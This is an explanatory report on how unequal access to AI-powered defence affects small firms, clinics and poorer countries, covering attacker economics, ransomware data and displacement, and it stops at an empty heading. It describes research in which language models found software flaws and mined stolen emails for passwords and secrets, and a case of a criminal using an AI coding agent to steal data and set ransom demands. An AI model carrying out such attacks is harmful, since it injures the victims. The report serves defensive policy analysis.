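# Unequal access to AI-powered defence and what happens to targets with few resources

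## Who is under-resourced, and what AI defence means

Governments, companies and health services use artificial intelligence (AI) to find flaws in software, spot intruders on networks, detect outbreaks of disease, design vaccines and catch fraud. Some people and organisations get this protection early, some late and some never. When researchers find a new flaw in widely used software, criminals who scan the internet for it will find large banks and small clinics alike. A large bank can look up which of its machines run the software, test the maker's fix the same night and watch for break-ins until every machine has the fix. A small clinic may have no list of its machines and nobody whose job is to read warnings about flaws.

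The clinic is an under-resourced target, meaning a person, organisation or country that lacks the money, staff or authority to defend itself to the usual standard. AI defence is the use of AI to prevent, detect or repair harm from hacking, disease or deception. Specialists disagree about whether it will narrow or widen the gap between the clinic's defences and the bank's.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a patch is an update that removes it. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no patch, from known ones, where attackers look for machines that still lack the available patch. Small victims mostly have to worry about the known ones. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), most successful break-ins still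 result from basic failings such as missing patches and unchanged default passwords. Many of those break-ins end in ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock or steal data and demand payment. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government.

### Small organisations, poorer countries and individuals

Schools, start-ups, small firms and local governments are the usual examples of organisations that struggle to protect themselves. In a survey reported by the World Economic Forum (2026), 46% of small organisations said they had too little cyber expertise, compared with 29% of large ones. But size is only a rough guide. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) adds to the list large companies with thin profit margins, as well as hospitals and airlines, which put safety before security. It also cites a 2019 US Senate report that found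 eight federal agencies badly underinvesting in security.

A poorer country has the same shortages as the clinic, but on a national scale. Many of its people run old or pirated software that receives no patches, and most security companies set their prices for large American buyers, as Venture in Security's *Lifting the world out of the cybersecurity poverty* points out. Its government may also depend on AI models that another government can withhold.

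Individuals have no security staff. They rely on their bank, their phone's maker and the platforms they use, and otherwise on advice, which does not protect people who cannot follow it. Das Chowdhury and Renaud, in *Ought should not assume can*, surveyed sixty older people about what might stop someone of their age from acting on security advice. They used the answers to draft a list of basic capabilities that a person needs before they can act on it.

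### The security poverty line

The security poverty line is the level of money and skill below which an organisation cannot protect itself adequately. Wendy Nather introduced the phrase in 2011, when she was a research director at 451 Research, as Levy recounts in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*. She had earlier run security for the Texas Education Agency, where she says she began with "a literal budget of zero, and no people" (Decipher, *Q&A*).

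In Cisco's *Breaking the cycle of security poverty* (2023), Nather lists four things that organisations below the security poverty line lack: money, expertise, capability and influence. Money pays for tools and staff, and expertise is knowing what to do with them. By capability she means what an organisation's circumstances allow it to do. For example, an organisation that does not run its own network cannot put controls on it, however much it knows, and a hospital may have to switch off access controls to save a life. Influence is the power to make suppliers behave securely. A bank can refuse to buy from a careless software company, while a clinic takes whatever patient-records system it can get.

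Nather's list explains why a grant often fails to lift an organisation above the line. Herr and colleagues observe that replacing old systems can be too complex even for an organisation with secure funding, and that larger firms keep hiring away the best security staff. An organisation can also drop below the line quickly. Nather (2025) said in a talk that one year's budget cuts, a breach, a pandemic or a war is enough.

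Nobody has set a numerical threshold for the line, and what counts as essential differs by industry and country, so estimates of how many organisations fall below it are rough. Herr and colleagues cite a British survey in which 36% of small and medium-sized firms placed themselves below the line in 2019, and a 2017 estimate of up to 75% for the healthcare industry. Both figures are old, and the British one is self-reported.

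Organisations above the line also have reason to care about those below it, because attackers can use a poorly defended supplier to reach its customers. Attackers broke into a small heating and ventilation contractor, used that access to reach the cash registers of its customer, the American retailer Target, and stole millions of shoppers' card details.

### What AI defence does in each field

Much of the work in cyber security begins with code. An AI system reads a program, identifies where it might fail, runs it with input chosen to cause the failure and, if it does fail, writes a correction and tests it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest, ending in August 2025, in which AI systems found, exploited and patched vulnerabilities in real open-source projects on their own. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a database engine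 inside most phones and browsers. Only attackers had known of the flaw, and it was patched before they could use it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe both cases.

AI also monitors networks. The software learns what ordinary logins and traffic look like, raises an alarm when something differs and, increasingly, investigates the alarm. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77% of the organisations surveyed said they had adopted AI for cyber security. They used it most for detecting phishing, the fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords (52%), then for responding to intrusions and anomalies (46%) and for analysing how users behave (40%). IBM's annual study of data breaches found that organisations making heavy use of security AI and automation saved over two million dollars per incident on average. Such organisations probably also have more staff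 and better records, which would explain part of the saving.

Public health agencies use AI to search news reports, clinic records, laboratory results and genetic material from sewage for signs of an unusual illness. Officials then have to confirm the signal and respond to it. Once scientists know the cause, AI can help them design medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests). Models predict the shapes of a virus's proteins, help identify which part a vaccine should target and rank drug candidates for testing. Clinical trials, manufacture and delivery come afterwards, so a country without factories or refrigerated transport gains little from a good design alone.

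Banks counter deception by using AI to score payments and hold back suspicious ones, while email and telephone companies filter messages and calls. Other tools look for deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to pass as real. These detectors typically search for statistical traces left by the generating software. A detector helps the target of a faked call only if it runs on that call and the warning arrives before they send money.

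### Four meanings of "access"

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the advantages of AI defence go to "those who can access, afford and operate the most capable systems". These are three separate requirements, and targets can also gain in another way that involves none of them.

In the most literal sense, access means permission to use a tool. AI companies sometimes release a capable model only to approved users, a practice called restricted access. Governments can also limit who uses a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. International users regained access to the more widely used of the two on 1 July.

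Using an open-weight model requires no such permission, because anyone, including an attacker, can download its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it. Running it still costs money, however. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than a clinic's computers could hold, though the clinic might rent time on someone else's copy.

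Ability to pay is a separate hurdle, even when the list price is low. Venture in Security cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that smaller companies pay at least three to five times as much per employee for some security tools as large ones do. Running costs also matter. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* summarises an argument by Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, who expects that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI across everything they own, while attackers can afford to use it against just one part.

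Someone also has to operate the tool. Nather gives the example of a vulnerability scanner, which achieves very little in an organisation where nobody has the power to change anything. Free software still needs people to run it, and many organisations cannot afford them. In the World Economic Forum's survey, the most common obstacle to using AI for cyber security was a lack of knowledge or skills, which 54% of organisations named.

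Finally, people can benefit from AI defence without operating anything. A phone that installs security updates automatically protects its owner from flaws they have never heard of. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that some of the largest technology companies' spending on security also protects people who use Apple's devices and firms that host services on Google's machines. Those firms must still defend their own software.

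This indirect route matters when deciding who should get a restricted model first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that tight restrictions could widen existing gaps, because water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities often lack even basic tools. It therefore argues for giving early access to software suppliers and security service providers, whose customers would also benefit. Similarly, a country without its own sequencing laboratory is safer if its neighbour detects an outbreak early and reports it.

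### Two expectations

Speakers at BSides Knoxville (2026), a security conference in Tennessee, advertised a session on AI and the poverty line with some blunt questions. Would AI save the have-nots, help only the "token-rich 1%", or mostly help the attackers? (Tokens are the units in which AI companies charge for use.)

AI could help under-resourced organisations by making security expertise cheaper. Levy counts roughly 359 million businesses worldwide, fewer than 35,000 of which employ a chief information security officer. He predicts that an AI agent that could choose security tools, set them up and keep watch would most help businesses with nobody in that role, since a bank, for example, already has a whole department. Levy's company, Sophos, sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction, but others also expect AI or automation to make up for missing expertise.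 Nather said in 2023 that the right automation could make up for much of the expertise that junior staff lack. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes how computers let people do things they do not understand. Schneier worries mainly about unskilled attackers, but he also expects an enormous benefit from AI that finds and fixes vulnerabilities automatically.

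Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* goes further and argues that defence probably has more to gain from automation than attack does. Even if that is true of defenders as a whole, it doesn't establish how much of the gain would go to the clinic.

On the pessimistic view, how much AI helps an organisation depends on what it already has. The bank can give an AI agent a full inventory of its machines, years of network records and engineers to check the results, while the clinic can give it almost nothing. Cleaveland (2026), in *Project Kaleidoscope*, doubts that food banks, volunteer fire departments and rural water utilities will find the time to train and run AI agents, even with free tools. She cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those working alone. The result suggests that these utilities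 lacked help more than software, though completing a programme does not show that a utility could withstand an attack. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and judged a "digital divide" almost certain.

Some specialists think the strongest AI models matter less than others assume. Experts quoted in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) expect AI mainly to worsen problems that companies already have. Ordinary precautions would then matter more than being approved to use those models. But Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC told Axios that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up, so a shortage of staff and money would still be a problem.

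Murphy and Stone draw on 2019 theoretical work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities. The attacker finds each one with probability *s*, and the defender independently finds and removes each one with the same probability. On average, the attacker then holds 100 × *s* × (1 − *s*) vulnerabilities that the defender has missed. That is 9 when *s* is 0.1, 25 at 0.5, 9 again at 0.9, and zero at 1. In this example, better tools on both sides hurt the defender at first and help later, because the number of vulnerabilities is limited.

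The bank may reach the later stage, but Murphy and Stone argue that many other organisations will not, because they do not respond as the theory assumes. They call these "trailing-edge organisations", which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. If a clinic stays at 0.1 while its attackers rise to 0.9, the number of vulnerabilities the attackers can use rises from 9 to 81. If the software's maker uses AI to find the vulnerabilities and installs the patches itself, the clinic's figure rises along with the bank's without anyone at the clinic having to do anything.

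## How attackers choose targets, and how cheap attacks change the choice

Most criminals who break into computers do it for money, so an attack has to earn more than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *V* the money the attacker collects if it does, and *c* the cost of the attempt, including finding the target, breaking in and turning the break-in into cash. An attempt brings in *p* × *V* on average, so it is worth making when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*.

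An organisation with poor defences can go unharmed for years because it has little that a criminal could sell, or because breaking in would take more work than the proceeds would justify. But spies, saboteurs and activists may attack a hospital or a water utility regardless of how much it can afford to pay.

### A worked example

In the table, which uses invented figures, an attacker could collect $20,000 from a small firm and $5 million from a large one. "Default protection" means security that a supplier switches on for every customer, such as automatic updates.

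| Target | *p* | *V* | *p* × *V* | *c* | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, attack by hand | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | $2,000 | No |
| Small firm, automated attack | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | $50 | Yes |
| Small firm, automated attack, default protection | 0.2% | $20,000 | $40 | $50 | No |
| Large firm | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Large firm, better defence | 0.2% | $5 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | No |

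When an attack cost $2,000, the small firm was safe as long as fewer than one attempt in ten would succeed. At $50, it is safe only if fewer than one in 400 would, so it needs defences forty times as good even though nothing about the firm has changed. Default protection is just enough to meet that standard, but the attack would become profitable again if its cost fell below $40.

The large firm's figures assume that skilled people still do the attacker's work. If automation cut the cost of that work by the same factor of forty, to $500, the firm would have to bring *p* down to 0.01% before attackers lost money. Cheap attacks are therefore bad for both firms, but the large firm has a security budget it can use to lower *p*, while the small one mostly depends on a supplier to lower it.

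### Why criminals left so many weak targets alone

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why most internet users seemed to come to no harm each year. Security specialists often assume that an attacker will use any way in that is open, which may be true of an attacker who has already chosen a victim. But an attacker working through a million people has to make money on the average attempt, and a trick that works on a few of them may cost too much to try on everyone. For example, knowing the name of somebody's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

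Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching more people adds little cost, as with a fraudulent email sent to two million people instead of one million. Researching each victim takes about twice as much work for twice as many victims, so an attacker who does it reaches far fewer people and needs each of them to be worth more than average. Wealth is so concentrated that, by Herley's figure, fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so everyone else faced only scalable attacks.

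There were also too few attackers to pursue every internet user. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley points out that when two billion people were online, even two million attackers would have had a thousand users each. Attackers therefore had to work out whom to pursue. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. As profitable targets get rarer, attackers miss a growing share of them. In one of Herley's examples, where one target in 100,000 is profitable and one attempt in ten must pay off, attackers can identify fewer than 1% of the profitable targets.

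Even a successful break-in did not guarantee money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so thieves needed "money mules", people who would pass the money on by an irreversible route, and each mule could be used for only one or two transfers. Herley reports that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million.

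Much of this evidence dates from around 2010, and the last part of the argument is the most outdated. Ransomware largely solved the problem of finding a buyer, because the victim wants the data back even if nobody else would pay for it. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) adds that Bitcoin changed the economics of malware by making illicit payments easier. Small organisations therefore became more valuable to criminals before AI played much part. Herley's article had already cited small American businesses as an example of a group that would need extra protection once criminals found a reliable way to profit from it.

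The rest of the argument depends on *c*, the cost of an attack, which Herley considered the main limit on attackers. If an attack cost nothing, criminals would use it against every target continuously, and people would receive far more spam than they do. A clinic that escaped attack because it was not worth the cost loses that protection if the cost falls.

### What AI does to the cost and the takings

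Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, argue that large language models will lower the cost of attacks. They calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an attack that exploits it. That cost hardly depends on how many people use the software. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with ten million, but not a thousand times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular products.

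Rarely used software is often poorly made, but having few users gave it some protection from attackers. Honest researchers stayed away too, since they win less recognition for finding flaws in it and small projects seldom pay rewards. A clinic's appointment system or a small council's payroll program could easily be this kind of software. If it costs only a few dollars to have a model search such a program for flaws, the number of users matters much less.

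To test the idea, Carlini and colleagues took 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to look for vulnerabilities. The model flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed 19 vulnerabilities, three of them high severity. They wrote to the developers, and only one replied and fixed the problem.

The model's work cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. Each extension had fewer than 1,000 users, so an attacker would have to make at least nine cents from every user to recover the $90, before paying anyone to check the 54 reports and build working attacks. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were very unlikely to be profitable at the time. They noted that companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for a comparable flaw.

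Human labour was the main obstacle, because the model could not confirm its own findings. The researchers expected confirmation to become almost free once models could do it themselves, as the systems in DARPA's contest did a few months later. The extension test therefore understates what a current model could do, but it is still a useful example of what an attacker spends money on.

AI may also raise *V*. Ordinary ransomware attacks every victim the same way and fails against anyone with a good backup. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to have a model read everything on a stolen machine and pick out what that victim would pay most to keep private. They call this achieving breadth and depth at once. Until now, criminals had to choose between studying one rich victim closely and attacking a million people crudely, and most people were safe from close study because it took too many hours.

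Researchers tested automated searches for sensitive information on half a million emails from about 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional tool found just over 300 passwords, and almost a third of its results were false alarms. A language model found over 600, and fewer than 5% of its results were wrong. Another model, given all of each employee's emails together, correctly identified one who was having an affair with a colleague.

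The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. Finding the affair took a stronger model, which would have cost several thousand dollars to run on the whole collection, or a few tens of dollars per employee. A criminal would probably not spend that on a random person in the hope of finding a secret. But prices were falling fast. GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. The emails are more than twenty years old, and Carlini and colleagues warn that people now send passwords by email far less often, so their results are better evidence of how the tools differ than of what an attacker would find today.

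One of the researchers' smaller tests is especially relevant to poorer countries. They translated 1,000 documents, half of which contained passwords, into several other languages. The conventional tool had found more than 300 of the passwords in English, but only 21 in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin. The language model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. Speakers of languages that criminals' tools handled badly had some accidental protection, which they are likely to lose.

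Attackers can also make do with unreliable models. If a tenth of their attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, they lose about a tenth of their income. A clinic that lets a model change its patient-records system can't tolerate mistakes as easily.

Ordinary safeguards still help, however. In another test, a model navigated a bank's website and prepared a $500 transfer, using about $3 of computing. The researchers had set up the access themselves, and a real thief would have failed because the bank, by default, asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient.

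### More attempts, and more varied ones

When attempts cost less, an attacker can make more of them. Most large-scale attacks today consist of copies of one technique, so defences that stop one copy usually stop them all. AI could make each attempt different, so that each would have its own chance of getting through. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) works out how this would affect a target with several layers of defence, such as passwords, filters and alarms.

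In Lohn's simplest model, an attacker must get past every layer of defence, and each layer fails independently with the same probability. If a defender has ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time, all ten fail together about once in 4,600 attempts, so five attempts have roughly a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. If the attacker makes a million attempts instead, 200,000 times as many, the defender needs about 25 such layers, only two and a half times as many, to keep the risk at 0.1%. Lohn concludes that a few more defences, or slightly better ones, can make up for exponential growth in attacks.

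This helps a bank that can add layers. Under the same formula, a clinic with three layers has a 34% chance of a breach after five varied attempts and a chance above 99.9% after a hundred. The bank with ten layers would face about a 2% chance after a hundred.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn from their failures, so that a layer stays broken once they have beaten it. These attackers will eventually get through any fixed set of layers unless the defender detects them first. Suppose a defender has 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through is then a little under 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% reduces that chance to around one in 100 million. But if nobody at the clinic reads the alerts, the detection rate is close to zero and extra layers only delay the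 attackers.

Lohn's 2026 analysis is mathematical and doesn't estimate the cost of an attack, so it can't show how far *c* has fallen. It does identify some limits on how much AI can speed up an attack. Network scans are already automated, stolen files can't move faster than the connection allows, and an attacker who sends a deceptive email still has to wait for someone to open it. Defenders can also slow attacks down by, for example, locking an account after repeated failed logins or requiring a person to approve risky actions. A software supplier could switch on both for all its customers.

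### When one target's defences affect another's

One target's defences can also affect the risk to others. If the bank improves its defences, criminals may attack the clinic instead. This shift of attacks from a target that has become harder to attack to one that has not is called displacement. Alternatively, the bank's defences may make crime less profitable in general, which would help protect the clinic too. The safety that one party gains from another's defences is called spillover protection.

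The best-known evidence comes from car theft. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt studied Lojack, a small radio transmitter that owners can have hidden in their cars. After a theft, the police switch it on and follow its signal. Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have one, so they have to treat every car as a risk.

Car thefts in Boston fell by half after Lojack trackers arrived, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a study by Ayres and Levitt. Other causes may have contributed to that drop, but Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three trackers in central cities prevented one theft a year. The trackers also led police to workshops that dismantled stolen cars, including 53 in Los Angeles. Owners who bought trackers and their insurers received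 less than 10% of the total benefit, so they had little reason to buy as many as would have been good for everyone.

Ayres and Levitt contrast this with defences that a criminal can see, such as barbed wire and deadbolts, which may send the criminal next door. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, a 2008 draft by Gonzalez-Navarro, describes how Ford later installed the same tracker in certain new models in some Mexican states, and how its dealers advertised which models had it. The 2013 paper, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, but that thieves made up 18% of that reduction by stealing unprotected cars of the same models in states without the tracker. The recognisable defence therefore pushed some thefts onto other owners, though most of the prevented thefts did not reappear among those cars.

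Some computer defences are visible to attackers and others are hidden. An attacker can often tell from outside whether a server runs an outdated program, but not whether its owner keeps good backups. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley proposes a hidden defence similar to Lojack, the car-tracking device: phantom bank accounts that exist only to waste attackers' effort. Attackers who can't tell them from real accounts would earn less per attempt, which would also benefit customers who take no precautions.

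The comparison with cars is imperfect because a thief can drive only one car at a time, and displacement depends on a limit of that sort. If a gang has enough people to carry out 50 break-ins a month among 1,000 equally exposed firms, each firm has a 5% chance of being a victim that month. If 500 of the firms become secure, the gang moves on to the others, whose chance rises to 10%. But if the gang has software that can attack all 1,000, it will attack the 500 weaker firms whether or not the rest improve, because it no longer has to choose. The secure firms then add nothing to the risk the weaker firms face, but that risk is far higher than when the gang could manage only 50 break-ins a month.

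Cheap attacks also weaken spillover protection. Suppose attackers cannot tell which of 100 firms like the small one in the table have default protection. An attempt earns $400 on average against an unprotected firm and $40 against a protected one. If each attempt costs $200, attackers will give up on the whole group once 56 firms have protection. If it costs $50, they will continue until 98 do. Partial coverage worked well against car thieves, who risked prison with every theft, but an automated attacker who risks little would be much harder to deter.

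Some limits on attackers will remain for a while despite automation. If people still have to negotiate ransoms and move the money, a gang with more break-ins than it can handle will pursue the victims likely to pay most. Displacement could then continue among the organisations that criminals have already broken into.

### Connected targets

Organisations that share a network can harm one another without any attacker choosing between them. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, begin with two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs, when neither re-checks the bags that passengers transfer from the other. In their numerical example screening costs 185 and an explosion costs 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of an explosion from its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. (The probabilities are exaggerated to keep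 the arithmetic simple.)

If the other airline screens, screening costs 185 and prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worth buying. If the other airline doesn't, screening prevents an expected loss of only 180, because a transferred bag may destroy the plane anyway, so it isn't worth the price. Each airline therefore wants to do whatever the other does. They could both screen and pay 185 each, or both refuse and lose 280 each on average, in which case neither gains by starting to screen alone.

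The problem is worse in computer networks, because a bomb explodes only once but an infected machine can infect all the others. With the same numbers, Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks gives protection for one machine a value of 180 if it shares the network with one unprotected machine, about 77 if it shares with nine, and about 1 if it shares with 49. The formula assumes that protection stops attacks from outside but not those that arrive through the network. Owners can reduce that danger by separating their machines, but many small organisations cannot because they do not run their own networks.

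A clinic that spends nothing on security may thus be making a reasonable choice, given what its neighbours do. Kunreuther and Heal discuss several ways out, including regulation, fines, subsidies and trade associations whose members refuse to deal with anyone unprotected. If everyone can afford protection and is only waiting for the others, a rule that binds them all is enough. But an organisation below the security poverty line may be unable to pay, and a fine or boycott would only make it poorer. A subsidy could help it, and better-off members of the network would have a selfish reason to contribute. Attackers reached the retailer Target through a heating contractor, for example, and Target might have gained more from securing that contractor than from some of its own defences.

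### What an average balance leaves out

If AI improves the tools of both attackers and defenders, which side gains more can depend on how much they invest. In the earlier calculation with 100 vulnerabilities, which is based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), attackers gain more while both sides invest little, and defenders gain more once both invest a lot. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

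This holds only in conflicts where the defender can cover every point an attacker might choose, and where full coverage of a point stops an attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship firing missiles at incoming missiles could ever meet these conditions, because its own missiles would get in each other's way. Full coverage is more plausible for a program, which has a limited number of flaws. But their model assumes that programmers add no new flaws. In practice, defenders would have to find most flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

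The good stage may arrive sooner if attackers and defenders use similar AI tools. They may then find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favours the defender. It would help the clinic too, as long as somebody fixes its copy of the software.

The model cannot show whether that happens, because it treats everyone with an interest in patching a system as a single defender. When the software's maker finds a flaw, the model treats it as closed for the maker, the bank and the clinic together. This is nearly true of an online service that the maker runs itself, but false for a clinic that has yet to install the patch. Murphy and Stone's point about trailing-edge organisations applies to such a clinic. Garfinkel and Dafoe also explain that the balance across a whole system means something like the balance for a typical pair of opponents,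 whereas an under-resourced target is by definition worse defended than a typical one.

Another invented example shows how an average can hide harm to most organisations. Suppose a country has ten large organisations and ninety small ones, and AI cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 20% to 2% for each large one but raises it from 5% to 6% for each small one. The average chance falls from 6.5% to 5.6%, even though ninety of the hundred organisations are worse off. If each breach costs a large organisation $5 million and a small one $20,000, the country's expected yearly losses fall by 89%, from about $10.1 million to $1.1 million.

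## What ransomware records show about who is hit

Ransomware is now the main way criminals make money from breaking into networks. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers about 22,600 breaches in the year to October 2025. It defines a breach as an incident in which someone unauthorised definitely obtained data. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the cases, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches, up from 44% a year earlier.

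Among the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew, about 96% had fewer than 1,000 employees. Small organisations would make up most of the victims even if criminals chose targets at random, because most organisations are small. Figures like this one therefore don't show that criminals prefer small organisations, although they are often used to support that claim.

### How a group gets in and sets its price

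Ransomware developers often rent their software to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks and share the takings. Many affiliates buy access to networks from brokers. In the offers Verizon examined, an ordinary user's account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. The most common product was a login to a virtual private network, which staff use to work from home. Other affiliates scan the internet for machines with a known vulnerability. Among small victims, Verizon found stolen login details in 38% of cases and unpatched flaws in internet-facing equipment in 29%.

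Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that attackers moved from the first machine to others in 76% of its cases from April to June 2026. They also copied data out in 76% of cases. They often worked through ordinary remote-support software. An outside technician might use the same program to repair a clinic's computers, so nobody there would be alarmed to see it.

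Some ransomware groups hardly choose their victims. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the Akira group used a single vulnerability to attack a record number of organisations in July and August 2025. Such groups mostly hit mid-sized companies, demand less than others and get paid more often than average. Other groups choose rich victims and put a lot of effort into each attack. Silent Ransom, for example, steals confidential files from law firms. Its members phone employees and pose as IT support, and some have walked into law offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer.

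Ransom demands depend on the victim's revenue. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the typical opening demand was about 1.3% of annual revenue, which would be $26,000 for a firm with revenue of $2 million and $6.5 million for one with $500 million. Even the smaller demand can justify buying a $700 login. If one in ten of the smaller firms paid half the opening demand, the gang would collect an average of $1,300 per victim, though that would also have to cover the gang's time.

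In Verizon's 2025 cases, 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay, and the median payment among the rest was $139,875. Falling payment rates push gangs to attack more organisations to earn the same income, which puts anyone with an unpatched machine at greater risk.

### What criminals have used AI for

Verizon also worked with Anthropic to study 793 malicious users of Anthropic's models whom Anthropic had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. They included many kinds of hackers, not only ransomware gangs. The typical user sought help with about 15 attack techniques. The median technique was already available in 55 known hacking tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the users as a high or critical risk.

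AI was therefore mostly saving attackers work on techniques that other attackers already knew. A well-run bank can detect most of those techniques, but they still succeed against a clinic with old software and nobody watching its network. Verizon warns that making simple attacks easier to carry out could widen the gap between organisations above and below the security poverty line.

Of the techniques these users wanted help with to get into a network, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Phishing's share of actual break-ins has barely changed in several years, so better-written messages may not be fooling many more employees. But exploited vulnerabilities rose from 20% of known entry routes in Verizon's previous edition to 31% in this one, overtaking stolen passwords. AI may have contributed to this, but investigators can seldom tell whether a model helped write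 the attacker's code.

In at least one case, a criminal used an AI model to help set ransom demands. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than encrypting it. Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of tailored extortion. The case shows that it is practical, but not that it is common. Anthropic can see only its own customers, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with any AI company.

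### Three measures of risk

People who say that small firms are "hit hardest" may mean that small firms make up most of the victims, that a small firm is more likely than a large one to be a victim, or that an attack costs a small firm more relative to its size. These can all be true, but none follows from the others. This table uses an invented country with 100,000 small firms and 1,000 large ones.

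| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms hit in a year | 900 | 100 |
| Share of all victims | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that a given firm is hit | 0.9% | 10% |
| Annual revenue of each firm | $2 million | $500 million |
| Loss from one attack | $60,000 | $2 million |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 3% | 0.4% |

Nine in ten ransomware victims are small firms, but a large firm is eleven times as likely to be hit. A successful attack costs a small firm over seven times as large a share of its revenue as it costs a large firm. Averaged over many years, the small firm loses $540 a year, or 0.027% of its revenue, and the large firm loses $200,000, or 0.04%, which makes the large firm slightly worse off by this measure. But the small firm loses nothing in most years, and then a single attack costs it $60,000, which may be more than its profit for the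 year.

Verizon's 96% is a share of victims, like the 90% in the table. In the United States, roughly 99.8% of firms have fewer than 1,000 employees. If that were also true of the population Verizon's victims came from, a large organisation would be about 20 times as likely as a small one to appear among them. This estimate is rough because the victims come from many countries and include schools and public bodies, but it suggests that criminals don't favour small firms. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Small- and Medium-Sized Business Snapshot* (2025) concluded that ransomware groups "don't seem to care what size an organization is". Coveware likewise calls the number of employees a weak predictor of extortion.

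The best figures on losses relative to revenue come from the *Breach Impact Study*, which analyses about 38,000 paid American insurance claims for cyber incidents of all kinds from 2019 to 2025. The median loss was about $38,000 for firms with revenue below $25 million and about $283,000 for those with more than $250 million. Among the smaller firms, one claim in ten exceeded 3% of annual revenue and one in forty exceeded 7%. Among larger firms, at most one claim in forty exceeded 2%.

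These figures leave out uninsured firms and incidents that cost less than the policyholder's deductible. They also leave out costs that the policies did not cover, so Verizon treats them as a minimum. A small uninsured firm would have to pay the whole cost itself.

### Why larger firms report more attacks

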